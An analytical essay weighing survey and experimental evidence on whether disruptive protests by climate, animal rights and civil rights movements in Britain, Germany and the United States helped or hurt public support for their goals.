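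Climate groups that blocked roads had little public support in Britain or Germany. In the summer of 2023, 16% of Britons viewed Just Stop Oil favourably. The share was 33% among Labour voters and 4% among Conservatives. In Germany that year, a More in Common survey found that 8% of people sympathised with Last Generation's street blockades and 85% disagreed with them (Clean Energy Wire, *Support for climate movement halves as Germans reject street blockades*).

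The best evidence on whether disruptive groups help moderate ones comes from surveys taken before and after a Just Stop Oil campaign on the M25, the motorway around London. For five days in November 2022, activists climbed the gantries above the road, often only one or two to a gantry, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had YouGov survey a nationally representative sample on the Friday before the campaign, then question 1,415 of the same people again in the ten days after it. YouGov asked how much they had heard about Just Stop Oil, on a four-point scale, and how they felt about Friends of the Earth, a charity that relies on petitions and legal challenges.

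Average identification with Friends of the Earth rose from 3.98 to 4.06 on a seven-point scale, and average support from 4.35 to 4.41. Each one-point increase in awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with an extra 0.14 points of identification (p = 0.004) and 0.09 points of support (p = 0.007), which is consistent with a positive radical flank effect.

The effect of increased awareness would be very small. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, because most people had already heard of Just Stop Oil. Even if the whole link were causal, this increase would have added about 0.03 points of identification and 0.02 of support, roughly a third of the rise in each. Social Change Lab also reported that the share of people supporting Friends of the Earth grew by 2.6 percentage points, but most of that growth probably had other causes.

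A link with awareness is also weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because how much people heard about the group depended on their own habits and interests. A commenter on *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, a post about earlier surveys, noted that the people most likely to hear about Just Stop Oil already care about the climate and may be more willing to move further in that direction.

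Questioning the same people twice solves part of this problem by removing the effect of lasting differences between them, such as age or a long-standing love of nature. It doesn't remove the effect of anything else that changed during the same fortnight. COP27, the UN's annual climate conference, opened the day before the blockade and ran for almost two weeks. Someone who followed it closely would have come across more news about Just Stop Oil, and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for reasons unrelated to the blockade. Or someone who became keener on Friends of the Earth might have started noticing stories about other climate groups.

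Support for climate policies rose during the fortnight, probably because of the conference. If awareness of Just Stop Oil were only a sign of following the conference, people whose awareness grew should also have become more supportive of those policies. Social Change Lab replies that they didn't. This is a good reply, and it fails only if the blockade reduced policy support among the same people whose support the conference was raising, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

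Like the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the survey may have encouraged the contrast it measured. The *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* introduced Just Stop Oil as a group that blocks roads and, in the next paragraph, Friends of the Earth as a charity that uses petitions. Both descriptions came with photographs.

In Germany the moderates seem to have fared worse. More in Common found that support for the climate movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in May 2023, with losses in every part of society. Hendrik Meyer, a researcher quoted by the University of Hamburg, thinks Last Generation's actions had rather negative outcomes there.

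If the blockades caused a fall that large, the climate movement lost far more support through guilt by association in Germany than it gained through contrast in Britain. But two surveys taken two years apart can't separate the effect of the blockades from those of a war and an energy crisis. Respondents may also have understood "climate movement" differently, probably thinking of schoolchildren on strike in 2021 and of people glued to the road by 2023. Some Germans may have withdrawn their support from Last Generation without thinking any less of Fridays for Future.

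### Support for the goal

Support for climate action held up much better than liking for the activists. In the M25 study, average support for a set of policies rose from 4.28 to 4.49 on a seven-point scale. The set included an end to new oil and gas licences, so it partly covered Just Stop Oil's demand. People whose awareness of the group grew more became slightly less supportive than others, by 0.05 points for each additional point of awareness, but chance could easily explain a difference that small (p = 0.19).

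Earlier that year, Social Change Lab had looked for a backfire effect when Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion blockaded refineries and oil depots and glued themselves to government buildings. YouGov surveyed three separate samples of about 2,000 people each, on 29 March before the protests, on 9 April during them, and on 19 April when most were over. In the last survey, 56% opposed the protests and 18% supported them. Average support for Just Stop Oil's goals had barely changed, from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 0.03 standard deviations to a rise of 0.10, so a substantial fall is unlikely. The questions described the goals without naming the group, so people were less likely to be simply reporting what they thought of the activists.

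These surveys had no comparison group of people who had not been exposed to the protests. Russia had invaded Ukraine a few weeks earlier, and the war was dominating the news. The war could have hidden some loss of support caused by the protests if it was making people more eager to give up oil, or a gain in support if it was making them more eager to drill at home.

Evidence of an actual gain in concern comes from Extinction Rebellion's protests in April 2019, when its supporters blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days and police made more than 1,000 arrests. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, surveyed 832 people before the blockades, 540 of them during the blockades and 442 afterwards. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 50%, and environmental concern rose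 by 0.16 standard deviations from the first survey to the last.

Kenward and Brick think the blockades probably contributed to this rise but cannot prove it. The school strikes were growing at the time, and a David Attenborough documentary on climate change had drawn a large audience. People who learned about Extinction Rebellion between surveys did not become more concerned than people who still hadn't heard of it. In a separate experiment, 1,441 people saw either an unrelated video or one of three reports on the blockades, and none of the reports raised average concern. Extinction Rebellion paid for the research, and Kenward took part in the protests. Kenward and Brick registered their main analyses in advance, which limits how much the funding or Kenward's involvement could have shaped the results. Nearly half the panel had dropped out by the end.

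A much larger German study reached a similar conclusion with a stronger design. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) used a national survey conducted throughout the year. Whether someone was interviewed just before or just after a protest was largely down to chance, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. Brehm and Gruhl compared 24,535 responses from the two weeks before and after 17 prominent protests between 2016 and 2020. The share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest (p = 0.012).

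Concern rose by about 1.0 point after Fridays for Future's strikes and by 1.6 points after civil disobedience, but the two figures did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that civil disobedience need not reduce concern, but weaker evidence about blocking commuters. Most of the civil disobedience took place at coal mines, a power station or a threatened forest, and only one of the protests studied blocked roads.

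Last Generation's blockades would be a better test. The group staged 619 protest events in 2022 and 2023, many of them in rush-hour traffic. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, compared people near 29 of the 2022 protests with people in areas that had none at the time. The share who worried a lot about the climate rose by 3.2 points more near the protests, but the result is compatible with anything from a relative fall of about 6 points to a relative rise of about 12. The method also leaves out any effect of national news, since people in the comparison areas could watch the same blockades on television.

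Streyczek found that climate worry and support for the Green Party rose a day or two before the protests and then faded. Last Generation seldom announced its plans, so some other news event had probably influenced both the public and the activists. In a simple comparison of opinion before and after a protest, a change that was already under way could look like an effect of the protest. Brehm and Gruhl checked for this by leaving out up to seven days before each protest, and their estimates stayed between 1.2 and 1.6 points.

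Together, these studies make a large loss of support for climate action unlikely, at least in the weeks after a protest. Their results are closer to those of Joly and colleagues, whose German readers disliked a blockade but not its demands, than to those of the French experiment in which disruption reduced support for climate policies. But a national survey could miss a small loss among people who pay close attention to a protest.

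### Priority and willingness to act

The largest change after the 2019 blockades was in salience. Kenward and Brick cite YouGov polls in which the share of people naming the environment as one of the country's three most important issues rose from about 17% just before the blockades to about 27% afterwards. Many of the people who newly named it must already have been worried, because concern rose only slightly. The blockades seem to have made the environment a higher priority for them without changing their opinions, though the documentary and the school strikes may also have helped.

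Just Stop Oil had a harder time repeating this. At the height of its April 2022 protests, British Google searches for it reached only 3% of Extinction Rebellion's peak. Social Change Lab suggests that the war in Ukraine drew attention away from the protests, and that most people who could be worried about the climate already were.

British newspapers published 106 articles mentioning oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August, after a summer in which Just Stop Oil disrupted sporting events. Coverage of licences tended to rise shortly after coverage of the group. But the Conservative government was also defending new licences that summer, which would have made news without any protests. In the months when newspapers wrote most about Just Stop Oil, they focused on the group itself, and coverage of licences did not keep pace.

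The evidence that disruption makes people more willing to act is weaker. During the April 2022 protests, the share of people who said they were likely to take some form of climate action rose from 8.7% to 11.3%. The change in average willingness was significant on its own (p = 0.02), but not after Social Change Lab corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested (p = 0.09). People became more willing to talk about the environment, write to their MP or join a legal march, but not significantly more willing to volunteer, give money or break the law. If the effect is real, radical protests may attract more recruits to moderate groups than to radical ones.

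Support for disruptive protest can also rise more than willingness to take part. In Kenward and Brick's experiment, a video made by Extinction Rebellion raised support for its disruption by 0.6 standard deviations but intentions to take part in activism by only 0.1. They cite research showing that more local Extinction Rebellion groups formed after April 2019, so some people did join. That growth slowed after a protest later that year at Canning Town in east London, which mostly disrupted poorer and ethnic minority Londoners.

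### Differences between sympathisers and opponents

In the M25 study, Social Change Lab saw signs that sympathisers and resistant observers had moved in opposite directions. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for climate policies among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who identified weakly with it.

The evidence that the blockade caused this split is weak. When Social Change Lab looked at people's overall levels of awareness and policy support, the interaction was highly significant (p < 0.001), but this pattern could exist without any protest effect. People who follow politics closely tend to have heard of Just Stop Oil and to hold firm views, so a keen environmentalist and a keen sceptic may both know a lot about the group and disagree about climate policy. Looking at changes in awareness and policy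 support is a better test, and there the interaction was in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.14).

Average support for disruption did not change significantly in Kenward and Brick's 2019 panel, but the answers became more spread out. So did people's intentions to take part in activism, but not their answers about environmental concern. Kenward and Brick think the spread in support for disruption came mainly from people who were already favourable becoming more so, because none of the reports in their experiment reduced support.

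A BBC report slightly raised support for disruption, while a *Daily Mail* article had no effect on that support but slightly reduced intentions to act. Exploratory tests suggested that reactions depended on whether people saw themselves as environmentalists, but not on whether they were left- or right-wing. Extinction Rebellion's own video may have raised concern among environmentalists and lowered it among everyone else. If this result holds up, studies that use party as a proxy for sympathy with the goal could miss the difference between environmentalists and other people.

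In Germany, concern rose after the protests that Brehm and Gruhl studied, by 3.0 points among right-leaning people, 2.1 among people in the centre and 1.7 among left-leaning people. The differences between these groups were not significant, so they don't show that protest works best on the right. But contrary to the usual claim, there was no sign of a backlash among likely opponents.

Brehm and Gruhl also tested whether protests raised concern more when the public was already concerned, which is close to the issue-level version of the claim. They found that the gain after a protest was about 1.4 points smaller for each additional ten points of prior concern (p = 0.016). When 90% of people were already concerned, a protest added about 0.8 points, which implies a gain of about 2.2 points when 80% were.

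This is the clearest field evidence against the idea that a protest gains more when more people already agree with it. But part of the pattern may arise because a popular cause has few people left to persuade. Concern was high throughout the period, so the study compares a popular cause with an even more popular one and provides little evidence about causes that most people reject. It also would not detect whether a protest led people who were already concerned to treat the climate as a priority.

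Sympathisers may have the most goodwill to lose. Schürmann's *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* found that blockades and attacks on art reduced sympathy for German climate protesters but did not change support for climate policies. The loss of sympathy was mainly among left-leaning people, as right-leaning people had little to begin with. These results fit More in Common's finding that support for the climate movement collapsed while Germans still saw climate change as a problem.

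That wider concern has held up less well in some places than in others. Europa-Universität Flensburg's *Climate Change Skepticism in Germany is Rising Sharply* reports that scepticism rose between 2022 and 2023, especially among people on the right. The rise coincided with Last Generation's campaign, but it was also larger among people who distrusted the government, so a reaction against government policy could explain it just as well.

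### The fate of the licence demand

British opinion on new oil and gas licences turned against Just Stop Oil's position for a while in 2023. YouGov found more support than opposition for a ban in May, an even split in June, and more opposition than support in July. The group was at its most visible in those months, so its protests seem to have backfired.

Berglund and colleagues doubt that the protests caused the change. Conservative voters accounted for most of it, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly towards a ban. In a small survey that July, 83% of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. People who don't know what a group is demanding are unlikely to turn against that demand because they dislike the group. Berglund and colleagues think Conservative voters were following the government, which argued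 that Britain needed its own oil and gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that the protesters were partly responsible. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because it opposed new licences. The group's unpopularity gave ministers an easy way to attack the policy, and this could have reduced support for it even among people who never learned what the group wanted. Two of the three researchers had also belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience. Whatever caused the drop in support, it had reversed by February 2025, when supporters of a ban again outnumbered opponents by about as much as in May 2023.

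Governments also used the group to justify tougher protest laws. In July 2024, a court sentenced five of its activists to between four and five years in prison. In the 2023 University of Bristol poll, 13% of people who put the environment among the country's top three issues favoured prison for nonviolent disruptive protesters, compared with 36% of everyone else.

In March 2025, Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests because it had won. Labour had come to power the previous year after promising not to issue new oil and gas licences, but the promise was not yet law. In November 2026, the government introduced a bill to ban new licences, Mishra reported in *UK government to ban new North Sea oil and gas licences* (2026). The bill would end the regulator's power to issue them but let companies keep producing in areas already licensed, according to Enerdata's *The UK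 moves to legally ban new North Sea oil and gas* (2026).

Just Stop Oil may have helped by making licences an issue on which the parties had to take sides. But Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests. Labour's leaders distanced themselves from the group, and Keir Starmer and Rachel Reeves both called it "pathetic". The policy also meant giving up less oil and gas than it once would have. North Sea production fell by 75% between 2000 and 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UK newspapers have already printed 63 editorials in 2026* (2026), and companies had already extracted most of the oil and gas they were likely to.

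The government also did not simply follow the polls, since it introduced the ban when the public was at best evenly divided. Two weeks earlier, it had approved gas production at Jackdaw, a North Sea field east of Aberdeen. Survation's *Six in ten Scots backed Jackdaw before the government approved it* (2026) reports that 62% of Scots had favoured this. Campaigners who wanted no new drilling therefore got only part of what they asked for.

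## Animal rights: disruption for a cause with limited support

Concern about the climate was high in the British and German surveys, so they can't show how disruption affects a cause that most people reject. Animal rights should be a better test, although its popularity depends heavily on what activists ask for.

### Opposing cruelty and ending animal farming

Most people object to how farms treat animals. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* cites British research in which 74% to 96% of the public found standard farming practices unacceptable, depending on the practice. In a poll by the campaign group Animal Think Tank (2024), 89% of people cared strongly about farmed animals' welfare. Modest reforms also appeal to American conservatives. Faunalytics' *Political Animals?* describes a study in which candidates who proposed stronger rules to reduce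 the number of animals on factory farms could expect 61% of the vote in a two-person race, and 55% among conservative voters.

Many disruptive groups want much more than that. Animal Rising, a British group that uses nonviolent direct action, wants a plant-based food system. In an Animal Think Tank survey of 2,000 Britons, one in four supported a law to protect all animals from being harmed, exploited or killed, even if it meant giving up meat, milk and eggs. Yet 45% agreed that it would be better if society eventually stopped using animals altogether. People seem more willing to endorse a distant ideal than a law that would change what they eat.

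American polls on bans are even harder to interpret. Sentient Media reports a 2023 survey in which 75% of adults favoured a ban on new factory farms. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies attitudes to animals, 43% supported a ban on slaughterhouses. But 97% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice, so most of the ban's supporters must have agreed with that too. When other researchers repeated the question about the ban, more than a quarter of its supporters said they hadn't understood what it would mean.

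Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes a more demanding version of the question. Respondents read an explanation of what slaughterhouses are, along with an argument for banning them and one against, and were asked to explain their answers. Of 2,698 Americans, 15.7% supported the ban and 67.7% opposed it. Different arguments might have produced a different figure. But a protest that starts a public debate will expose people to both sides, so answers given after hearing both may be the better guide to what disruption can achieve.

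Something similar seems to have happened in Switzerland, where early polls on an initiative to abolish factory farming showed a nearly even split, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *Swiss reject ban on factory farming averting price crisis flags industry*. In the September 2022 vote, only 37.1% were in favour, and the initiative won in one of the 26 cantons (Swiss Federal Statistical Office, 2022).

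The Apollo questionnaire used this figure as evidence of low support for the animal movement, but the Swiss proposal was far milder than an end to animal farming. It would have given cows, pigs and chickens more space and regular access to the outdoors, with up to 25 years for farmers to adapt. In a campaign review that Naoki Peter published, the organisers say the debate centred on whether Swiss law was already strict enough. The Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative* calls that law one of the strictest in the world. Someone could therefore care a great deal about animals and still vote no. A vote on ending animal farming would presumably have won much less support.

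### The Grand National protest

On 15 April 2023, Animal Rising activists got onto the course of the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, just before the start. Racing365's *Animal Rising has no plans to interfere with this year’s Grand National* reports that some tried to glue themselves to a fence, the race began about 15 minutes late, and police made over 100 arrests. More than 400 media articles mentioned the group in a single day.

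According to Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*, Social Change Lab surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,997 people before the protest and surveyed 1,720 afterwards. As in the M25 study, researchers Rogers, Özden and colleagues compared changes in how much people had heard about the group or its protest with changes in their views.

People whose awareness grew more had thought more about animal welfare in the past week. But they became less likely than others to agree that society has a broken relationship with animals, or that it needs to change how it treats animals used for entertainment and food. Their attitudes to vegans worsened too. This is evidence of backfire in the strict sense, on questions Animal Rising had chosen to measure views it wanted to change.

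The losses came only from people whose views were already unfavourable. People with very favourable views became even more favourable, but there were few of them, so the overall effect was negative. Of the surveys around real protests, this one comes closest to the usual claim that sympathisers and resistant observers move apart.

The very favourable group must have been much smaller than the 89% who say they care strongly about farmed animals. Most of its members probably already accepted much of Animal Rising's argument. Ordinary concern for animals does not seem to have been enough to make people respond favourably.

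Awareness may not have caused these changes, since people who were already becoming irritated with vegans may have followed the story more closely. Support for Animal Rising also varied with where people heard about the protest. Compared with people who heard about it on the BBC, support was lower among those who heard on ITV and higher among those who heard from the *Guardian*, social media or friends. These differences remained after Rogers and colleagues adjusted for politics and attitudes to animals, but people who choose the *Guardian* may differ in other ways.

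Özden was previously involved with Animal Rebellion, now called Animal Rising. That is a reason for caution about the study's favourable findings, but it makes the unfavourable ones more credible.

### Six months later

The backlash seems to have been short-lived. Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* describes a follow-up with 1,356 respondents six months after the race. Awareness of the protest was no longer strongly linked to negative views about animals, even among people who had reacted badly at first. But the gain in attention had also disappeared, and people were thinking about animal welfare no more often than before the protest.

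A weaker link with awareness doesn't prove that the damage had completely gone. As people forget what they heard about a 15-minute delay to a horse race, their answers about awareness become less accurate, which would weaken the link even if their views had not recovered. Still, a separate sample of 1,441 people held more favourable views about animals than the public had before the race. Any lasting harm from the protest was small enough for other influences to outweigh.

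Social Change Lab's director, Mabli Jones, went further and said that such protests might even help bring about a shift in attitudes. Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest* suggests that people's anger at the activists faded while the idea that society treats animals unacceptably remained. It also acknowledges that unrelated events could explain the improvement in attitudes. That seems at least as likely, because The Ecologist reports that attitudes improved whether or not people knew about the protest. People who had never heard of it could have picked up the idea from those who had, but the surveys don't show that they did.

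### Donations from existing sympathisers

The protest did much better at mobilising people. Direct donations to Animal Rising rose sharply in the following days, to their highest level of the year apart from one day in February. Sign-ups to take action with the group had already jumped when a journalist leaked its plans, and they peaked again just before the race. Much of the recruitment therefore came from publicity about the protest before it happened.

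Social Change Lab later looked for the same pattern across many protests by Animal Rising and Just Stop Oil. According to Faunalytics' *Do Protests Need To Make Sense To Make Money?*, the researchers used donation records from 2021 to 2023 for Animal Rising and from 2022 to 2023 for Just Stop Oil. They had the language model GPT-4 rate each protest's disruptiveness and "action logic", meaning how directly the protest related to its issue. Camping in a forest to stop a pipeline has high action logic, while throwing soup at a painting to protest against climate change has low action logic.

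Weeks with a protest brought an average of 58 more donations than other weeks, and each additional protest in a week was associated with about 20 more. The Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, reports that highly disruptive protests with little obvious connection to the issue received the most media coverage and, in turn, generated more donations. Having little obvious connection to the issue seemed to increase donations mainly by attracting coverage. The effect of disruptiveness depended less on traditional media coverage, perhaps because people also saw the protests on social media, which the study didn't count.

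The researchers adjusted for the general growth in donations and for outside events that drew attention to the issues. But groups may ask for money more often in weeks when they protest, and those appeals could have brought in some of the extra donations.

Fifty-eight donations show that a protest reached a few people willing to fund more of the same, but they are almost no evidence of what the millions who weren't willing thought of it. If a quarter of British adults would support a law against using animals for food, Animal Rising has more than ten million potential sympathisers and needs only a tiny fraction of them to donate. A group can therefore grow while its cause becomes less popular, as Animal Rising seems to have done in the weeks after the Grand National.

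This is also why low public support for a goal may hurt fundraising less than it hurts a referendum campaign. The donation study could have tested this by comparing the two groups, since Just Stop Oil's broad goal had far more public support than an end to animal farming. But its main results combine the groups, so they don't show whether the gain was equally large for both or came mostly from one.

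### Experiments with vegan and animal rights protests

*The vegan dilemma* reports two experiments on whether disruption makes people think worse of vegans. The participants in the first were 325 Australians and 124 Britons, none of them vegetarian or vegan. Some of them read real news articles about vegan protests. According to Faunalytics' *Do Disruptive Protests Help Vegan Advocacy?*, some of these protests were peaceful and others were disruptive, such as one that blocked traffic for 45 minutes. Disruption worsened attitudes to vegans only among women. Men had more negative views of vegans overall, so women may have had more goodwill to lose. But the difference could also be due to chance, because it did not appear in the second, larger experiment.

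That experiment gave 934 Australian undergraduates articles about either vegan protests or protests against fast fashion. *The vegan dilemma* found that those who read about vegan protests had worse attitudes to vegans and agreed more strongly that eating meat is natural, necessary and normal. Whether the protest was disruptive made no significant difference to either measure, but the students felt less similar to disruptive protesters than to peaceful ones.

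In the experiment, vegans who blocked traffic did no more damage than those who didn't. This counts against the idea that disruption is especially harmful to unpopular causes, and suggests that people may react badly to vegan protest of any kind. The researchers explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. A student who likes animals but had chicken for lunch can reduce the conflict by deciding that eating meat is natural. The researchers also thought the articles' language about death might have made readers defensive.

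Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a vegan protest from that of any reminder that vegans disapprove of eating meat, because students in the fast-fashion group hadn't read about vegans beforehand. An ordinary article about a vegan restaurant might have had the same effect. The participants were psychology students with an average age of just under 20, so they don't represent the public well. Because the articles were real, they also differed in more than the cause and the amount of disruption.

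A larger British experiment by Social Change Lab varied the protests more systematically. Its 4,757 participants read short descriptions of activists disrupting a horse race, taking sheep from a farm or blockading a KFC drive-through. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* reports that the activists' message also varied, appealing to people's values, describing the harm done to animals and the environment, or presenting a plant-based food system as the solution. Most combinations of protest and message worsened attitudes to animals, reduced support for policies to protect them and made people less willing to take action.

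For *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, Social Change Lab deliberately recruited people with above-average concern for animals. If only resistant observers reacted badly to disruption, this selection should have removed most of the harm, but it didn't. Social Change Lab thinks a representative sample would have reacted even worse, which is reasonable but untested.

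This may not contradict the Grand National survey, in which the most favourable people responded well. A person can be more concerned about animals than most and still enjoy eating meat. Such people sympathise with the broad goal but probably not with the demand for a plant-based food system, which was one of the messages that did relatively badly.

### Guilt, targets and attention

Greater awareness of the Grand National protest was associated with worse attitudes to animals, whereas awareness of the M25 blockade had no clear link with support for climate policies. Low public support for animal rights might explain the difference, but the two protests also differed in several other ways. The French experiment found a backlash against climate policies too, so backlash is not limited to unpopular causes.

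Guilt about eating meat is perhaps the most serious rival explanation. Most people eat animals, so a protest against farming can feel more like a personal accusation than a protest against oil licences. In four experiments, *Efforts to overcome vegetarian-induced dissonance among meat eaters* found, among other things, that expecting moral criticism from vegetarians made meat-eaters defend their habits more. *The cost of attributing moral blame* argues that animal rights campaigns may undermine themselves by blaming consumers, citing a picture of chicks in a blender captioned "the little victims of your morning fry up".

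Guilt can't explain every negative reaction to disruptive protest, though. Faunalytics' *Planting Seeds* compared several kinds of animal advocacy with a control condition. After watching a disruptive protest, meat-eaters ate more animal products, according to Surge's *Which animal advocacy tactics are most effective?*. But people who saw themselves as meat-avoiders also became less likely to sign a petition or pledge to change their diet. They have less to feel guilty about and are probably more sympathetic to the cause, so neither guilt nor low sympathy explains their reaction well. Some may not have wanted to identify with the activists they saw.

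The choice of target probably matters too. In Social Change Lab's experiment, the KFC blockade did the most harm and the horse race disruption the least. Blockading a KFC inconveniences customers but also accuses them of doing something wrong, so inconvenience or guilt could explain this result equally well. Animal Rising wanted the race disruption to make people think about animals used for food as well as entertainment, but *Used like Pawns or Treated like Kings?* describes media attention on the Grand National and racing in general. The race's organisers changed some rules the following year to protect horses. If the protest contributed to this, it won a concession from the racing industry despite losing public support.

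Companies can also give in to demands that would struggle to become law. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 animal groups, threatens retailers with protests if they refuse to stop selling eggs from caged hens, and it has won commitments in many countries. Its demand is much more popular than an end to animal farming, and protest is only one part of its campaigns, so these successes don't show that disruption works for unpopular demands. A British campaign against the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences frightened several businesses into cutting ties with it, and some activists firebombed employees' cars. The government prosecuted many of the campaigners and introduced tougher laws, but the company survived.

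Low salience might explain why opinions moved at all. People who seldom think about farmed animals may hold weak views that one irritating news story can shift for a few weeks, which would fit the fading of the Grand National backlash. But low salience doesn't predict the direction of the change, and some scholars in the Apollo survey expected it to make disruption more helpful. Social Change Lab could use its existing data to test whether the people who had thought least about animals before the race changed their views the most.

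Low support is harder to separate from guilt, because the demand most people reject also threatens their diet. Simpson and colleagues varied an animal rights group's demand and its tactics independently, but all their participants read about a protest, and both demands concerned meat. A better test would compare protests against factory farming with protests against animal experiments. In February 2022, only 20.9% of Swiss voters supported a ban on animal and human experiments, far fewer than supported the factory farming initiative that September. Yet protesters outside a laboratory accuse most people of much less than protesters outside a butcher's shop do.

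The laboratory protest should cause more backlash if low support is the reason, and the butcher's shop protest should cause more if guilt is. To test this, the researchers would need to keep the amount of disruption the same, measure sympathy with each demand beforehand and include a group that read about no protest. None of the studies described here makes that comparison, so there is much better evidence that animal rights protest can backfire in the short term than that low public support is the reason.

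## Civil rights: sit-ins, marches and riots in a divided country

In a 1964 poll, 74% of Americans thought mass demonstrations would hurt the cause of racial equality. Americans gave very different answers when pollsters asked about the civil rights movement's goals rather than its tactics.

### Support for desegregation by region

*Trends in White Attitudes Toward Negroes* (Schwartz, 1967) compiles surveys by the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) and other pollsters from 1942 to 1965. In 1942, 69% of white Americans wanted separate restaurants for Black and white people. In December 1963, NORC asked whether Black people should have the right to use "the same parks, restaurants, and hotels as white people", and 71% of whites agreed.

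About 82% of whites outside the South agreed, compared with 42% of white southerners, when Schwartz's results are combined across education levels. Within the South, whites who had been to college were much more likely to agree (59%) than those who had not gone beyond grade school (26%).

Answers to other questions were similarly divided by region. The figures below for the bus ruling and the Civil Rights Act come from two Gallup sources, and the others come from Schwartz.

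| Question | Outside the South | South |
|---|---|---|
| Approved of the Supreme Court ruling against segregated buses and trains, July 1957 | 70% | 27% |
| Agreed with equal use of parks, restaurants and hotels, December 1963 (whites) | 82% | 42% |
| Wanted a law giving everyone the right to service in public places, January 1964 | 71% | 20% |
| Approved of the Civil Rights Act, September 1964 (whites) | 61% | 24% |

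Support also depended on how much people thought the government should do. In June 1963, Gallup described a law that would give everyone the right to service in hotels, restaurants and theatres, and asked, "Would you like to see Congress pass such a law, or not?" Nationally, 49% said yes, rising to 61% by January 1964.

President Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act that July. Two months later, Gallup found that 59% of people approved of the new law and 31% disapproved. Almost 90% of those who disapproved thought it went too far, so very few were activists who wanted a stronger law. Among Black Americans, 96% approved.

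But when Gallup asked in October how the government should enforce the law, only 23% wanted strict enforcement from the beginning, while 62% preferred a gradual approach based on persuasion. Schwartz notes that more than 60% of northerners also preferred the gradual approach. Another polling company found much the same, according to Pew Research Center's *50 years ago mixed views about civil rights but support for Selma* (2020). The movement therefore had a national majority for its principle and its law, but not for the pace many activists wanted.

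### Disapproval of the protests

In 1961, 66% of Americans approved of the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated buses and trains, up from 60% in 1957. That spring, Black and white activists called Freedom Riders rode buses through the South to challenge the segregation that continued despite the ruling. Mobs attacked them in Alabama.

The original questions and results are in the Roper Center's *iPOLL Search Results*. Gallup asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of what the 'Freedom Riders' are doing?" Among people who could say something about who the riders were, 61% disapproved and 22% approved. Gallup also asked everyone whether sit-ins, "freedom buses" and other demonstrations would hurt or help the chances of integration in the South, and 57% said they would hurt. Schwartz treats these questions and the one about the ruling as coming from the same survey. If they did, at least 23%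 of Americans approved of the ruling but thought the protests would hurt integration.

NORC's survey of December 1963 shows an even wider gap between support for the goal and support for the tactics. NORC asked white people how they felt about the actions Black people had recently taken to get what they wanted. Schwartz divided the respondents into six groups by region and education, and fewer than half of each group said they generally approved. This was true even of college-educated northerners, 94% of whom supported equal access to parks, restaurants and hotels. At least 44% of that group must therefore have supported equal access without approving of the actions.

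Even so, sympathisers were more forgiving of the protests than resistant observers were. Approval of the protests, much like support for equal rights, was higher in the North than in the South and rose with education. This only loosely fits the observer-level version of the claim, because it shows who disliked the protests but not whose support for equal rights they changed.

These polls are also a poor guide to how people felt about disruption in particular. In August 1963, Gallup asked about the coming March on Washington, a mass rally that did not depend on blocking roads or occupying shops. Of the 71% who had heard about it, 23% viewed it favourably and 60% unfavourably. Some critics expected violence, and others thought the rally would achieve nothing. The 74% figure likewise comes from a question about "mass demonstrations", which covers marches as well as sit-ins.

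The wording of other questions encouraged a negative answer. In October 1964, 73% told Gallup that Black people should stop demonstrating, but the question included the words "now that they have made their point". People who would have defended the earlier protests could easily have agreed.

The public viewed protesters more favourably when asked to choose between them and their opponents. In May 1965, when the pollster Louis Harris asked which side people had favoured in the conflict over voting rights in Selma, Alabama, 48% chose civil rights groups and 21% chose the state. Two months later, 45% thought that demonstrations had hurt the advancement of Black people's rights and 36% thought they had helped, a much narrower gap than in Gallup's 1964 poll. Selma may have improved the reputation of protest, but the two pollsters also worded their questions differently.

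Black Americans viewed protest much more favourably. In a 1963 NORC survey, 72% said they would join a peaceful march, parade or picket for equal rights in their area. In 1969, 70% thought sit-ins, boycotts and similar actions had helped Black people win their rights, while 14% thought they had hurt. But supporting the goal did not mean supporting every tactic. In January 1965, 64% of Black respondents told Harris it was a bad idea to keep children out of school to protest against segregation.

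### Whether the protests cost the goal support

Support for desegregation rose even as people turned against the demonstrations, which suggests that disruption did not cause a large backfire. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who thought mass demonstrations hurt the cause grew from 60% in June 1963 to 74% in May 1964. During the first seven months of that period, support for a law on equal service in public places grew by 12 points. Among whites, agreement with equal use of parks, restaurants and hotels also rose slightly, from 71% in December 1963 to 75% in June 1965.

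The protests may have helped by making segregation a national issue, but these polls can't show whether they did. President Kennedy was also campaigning for a civil rights law in 1963, and his assassination that November may have made people more willing to support it. Support for integration had also been growing for two decades. The polls do show that a large majority can believe protests are damaging a cause while support for the cause is rising.

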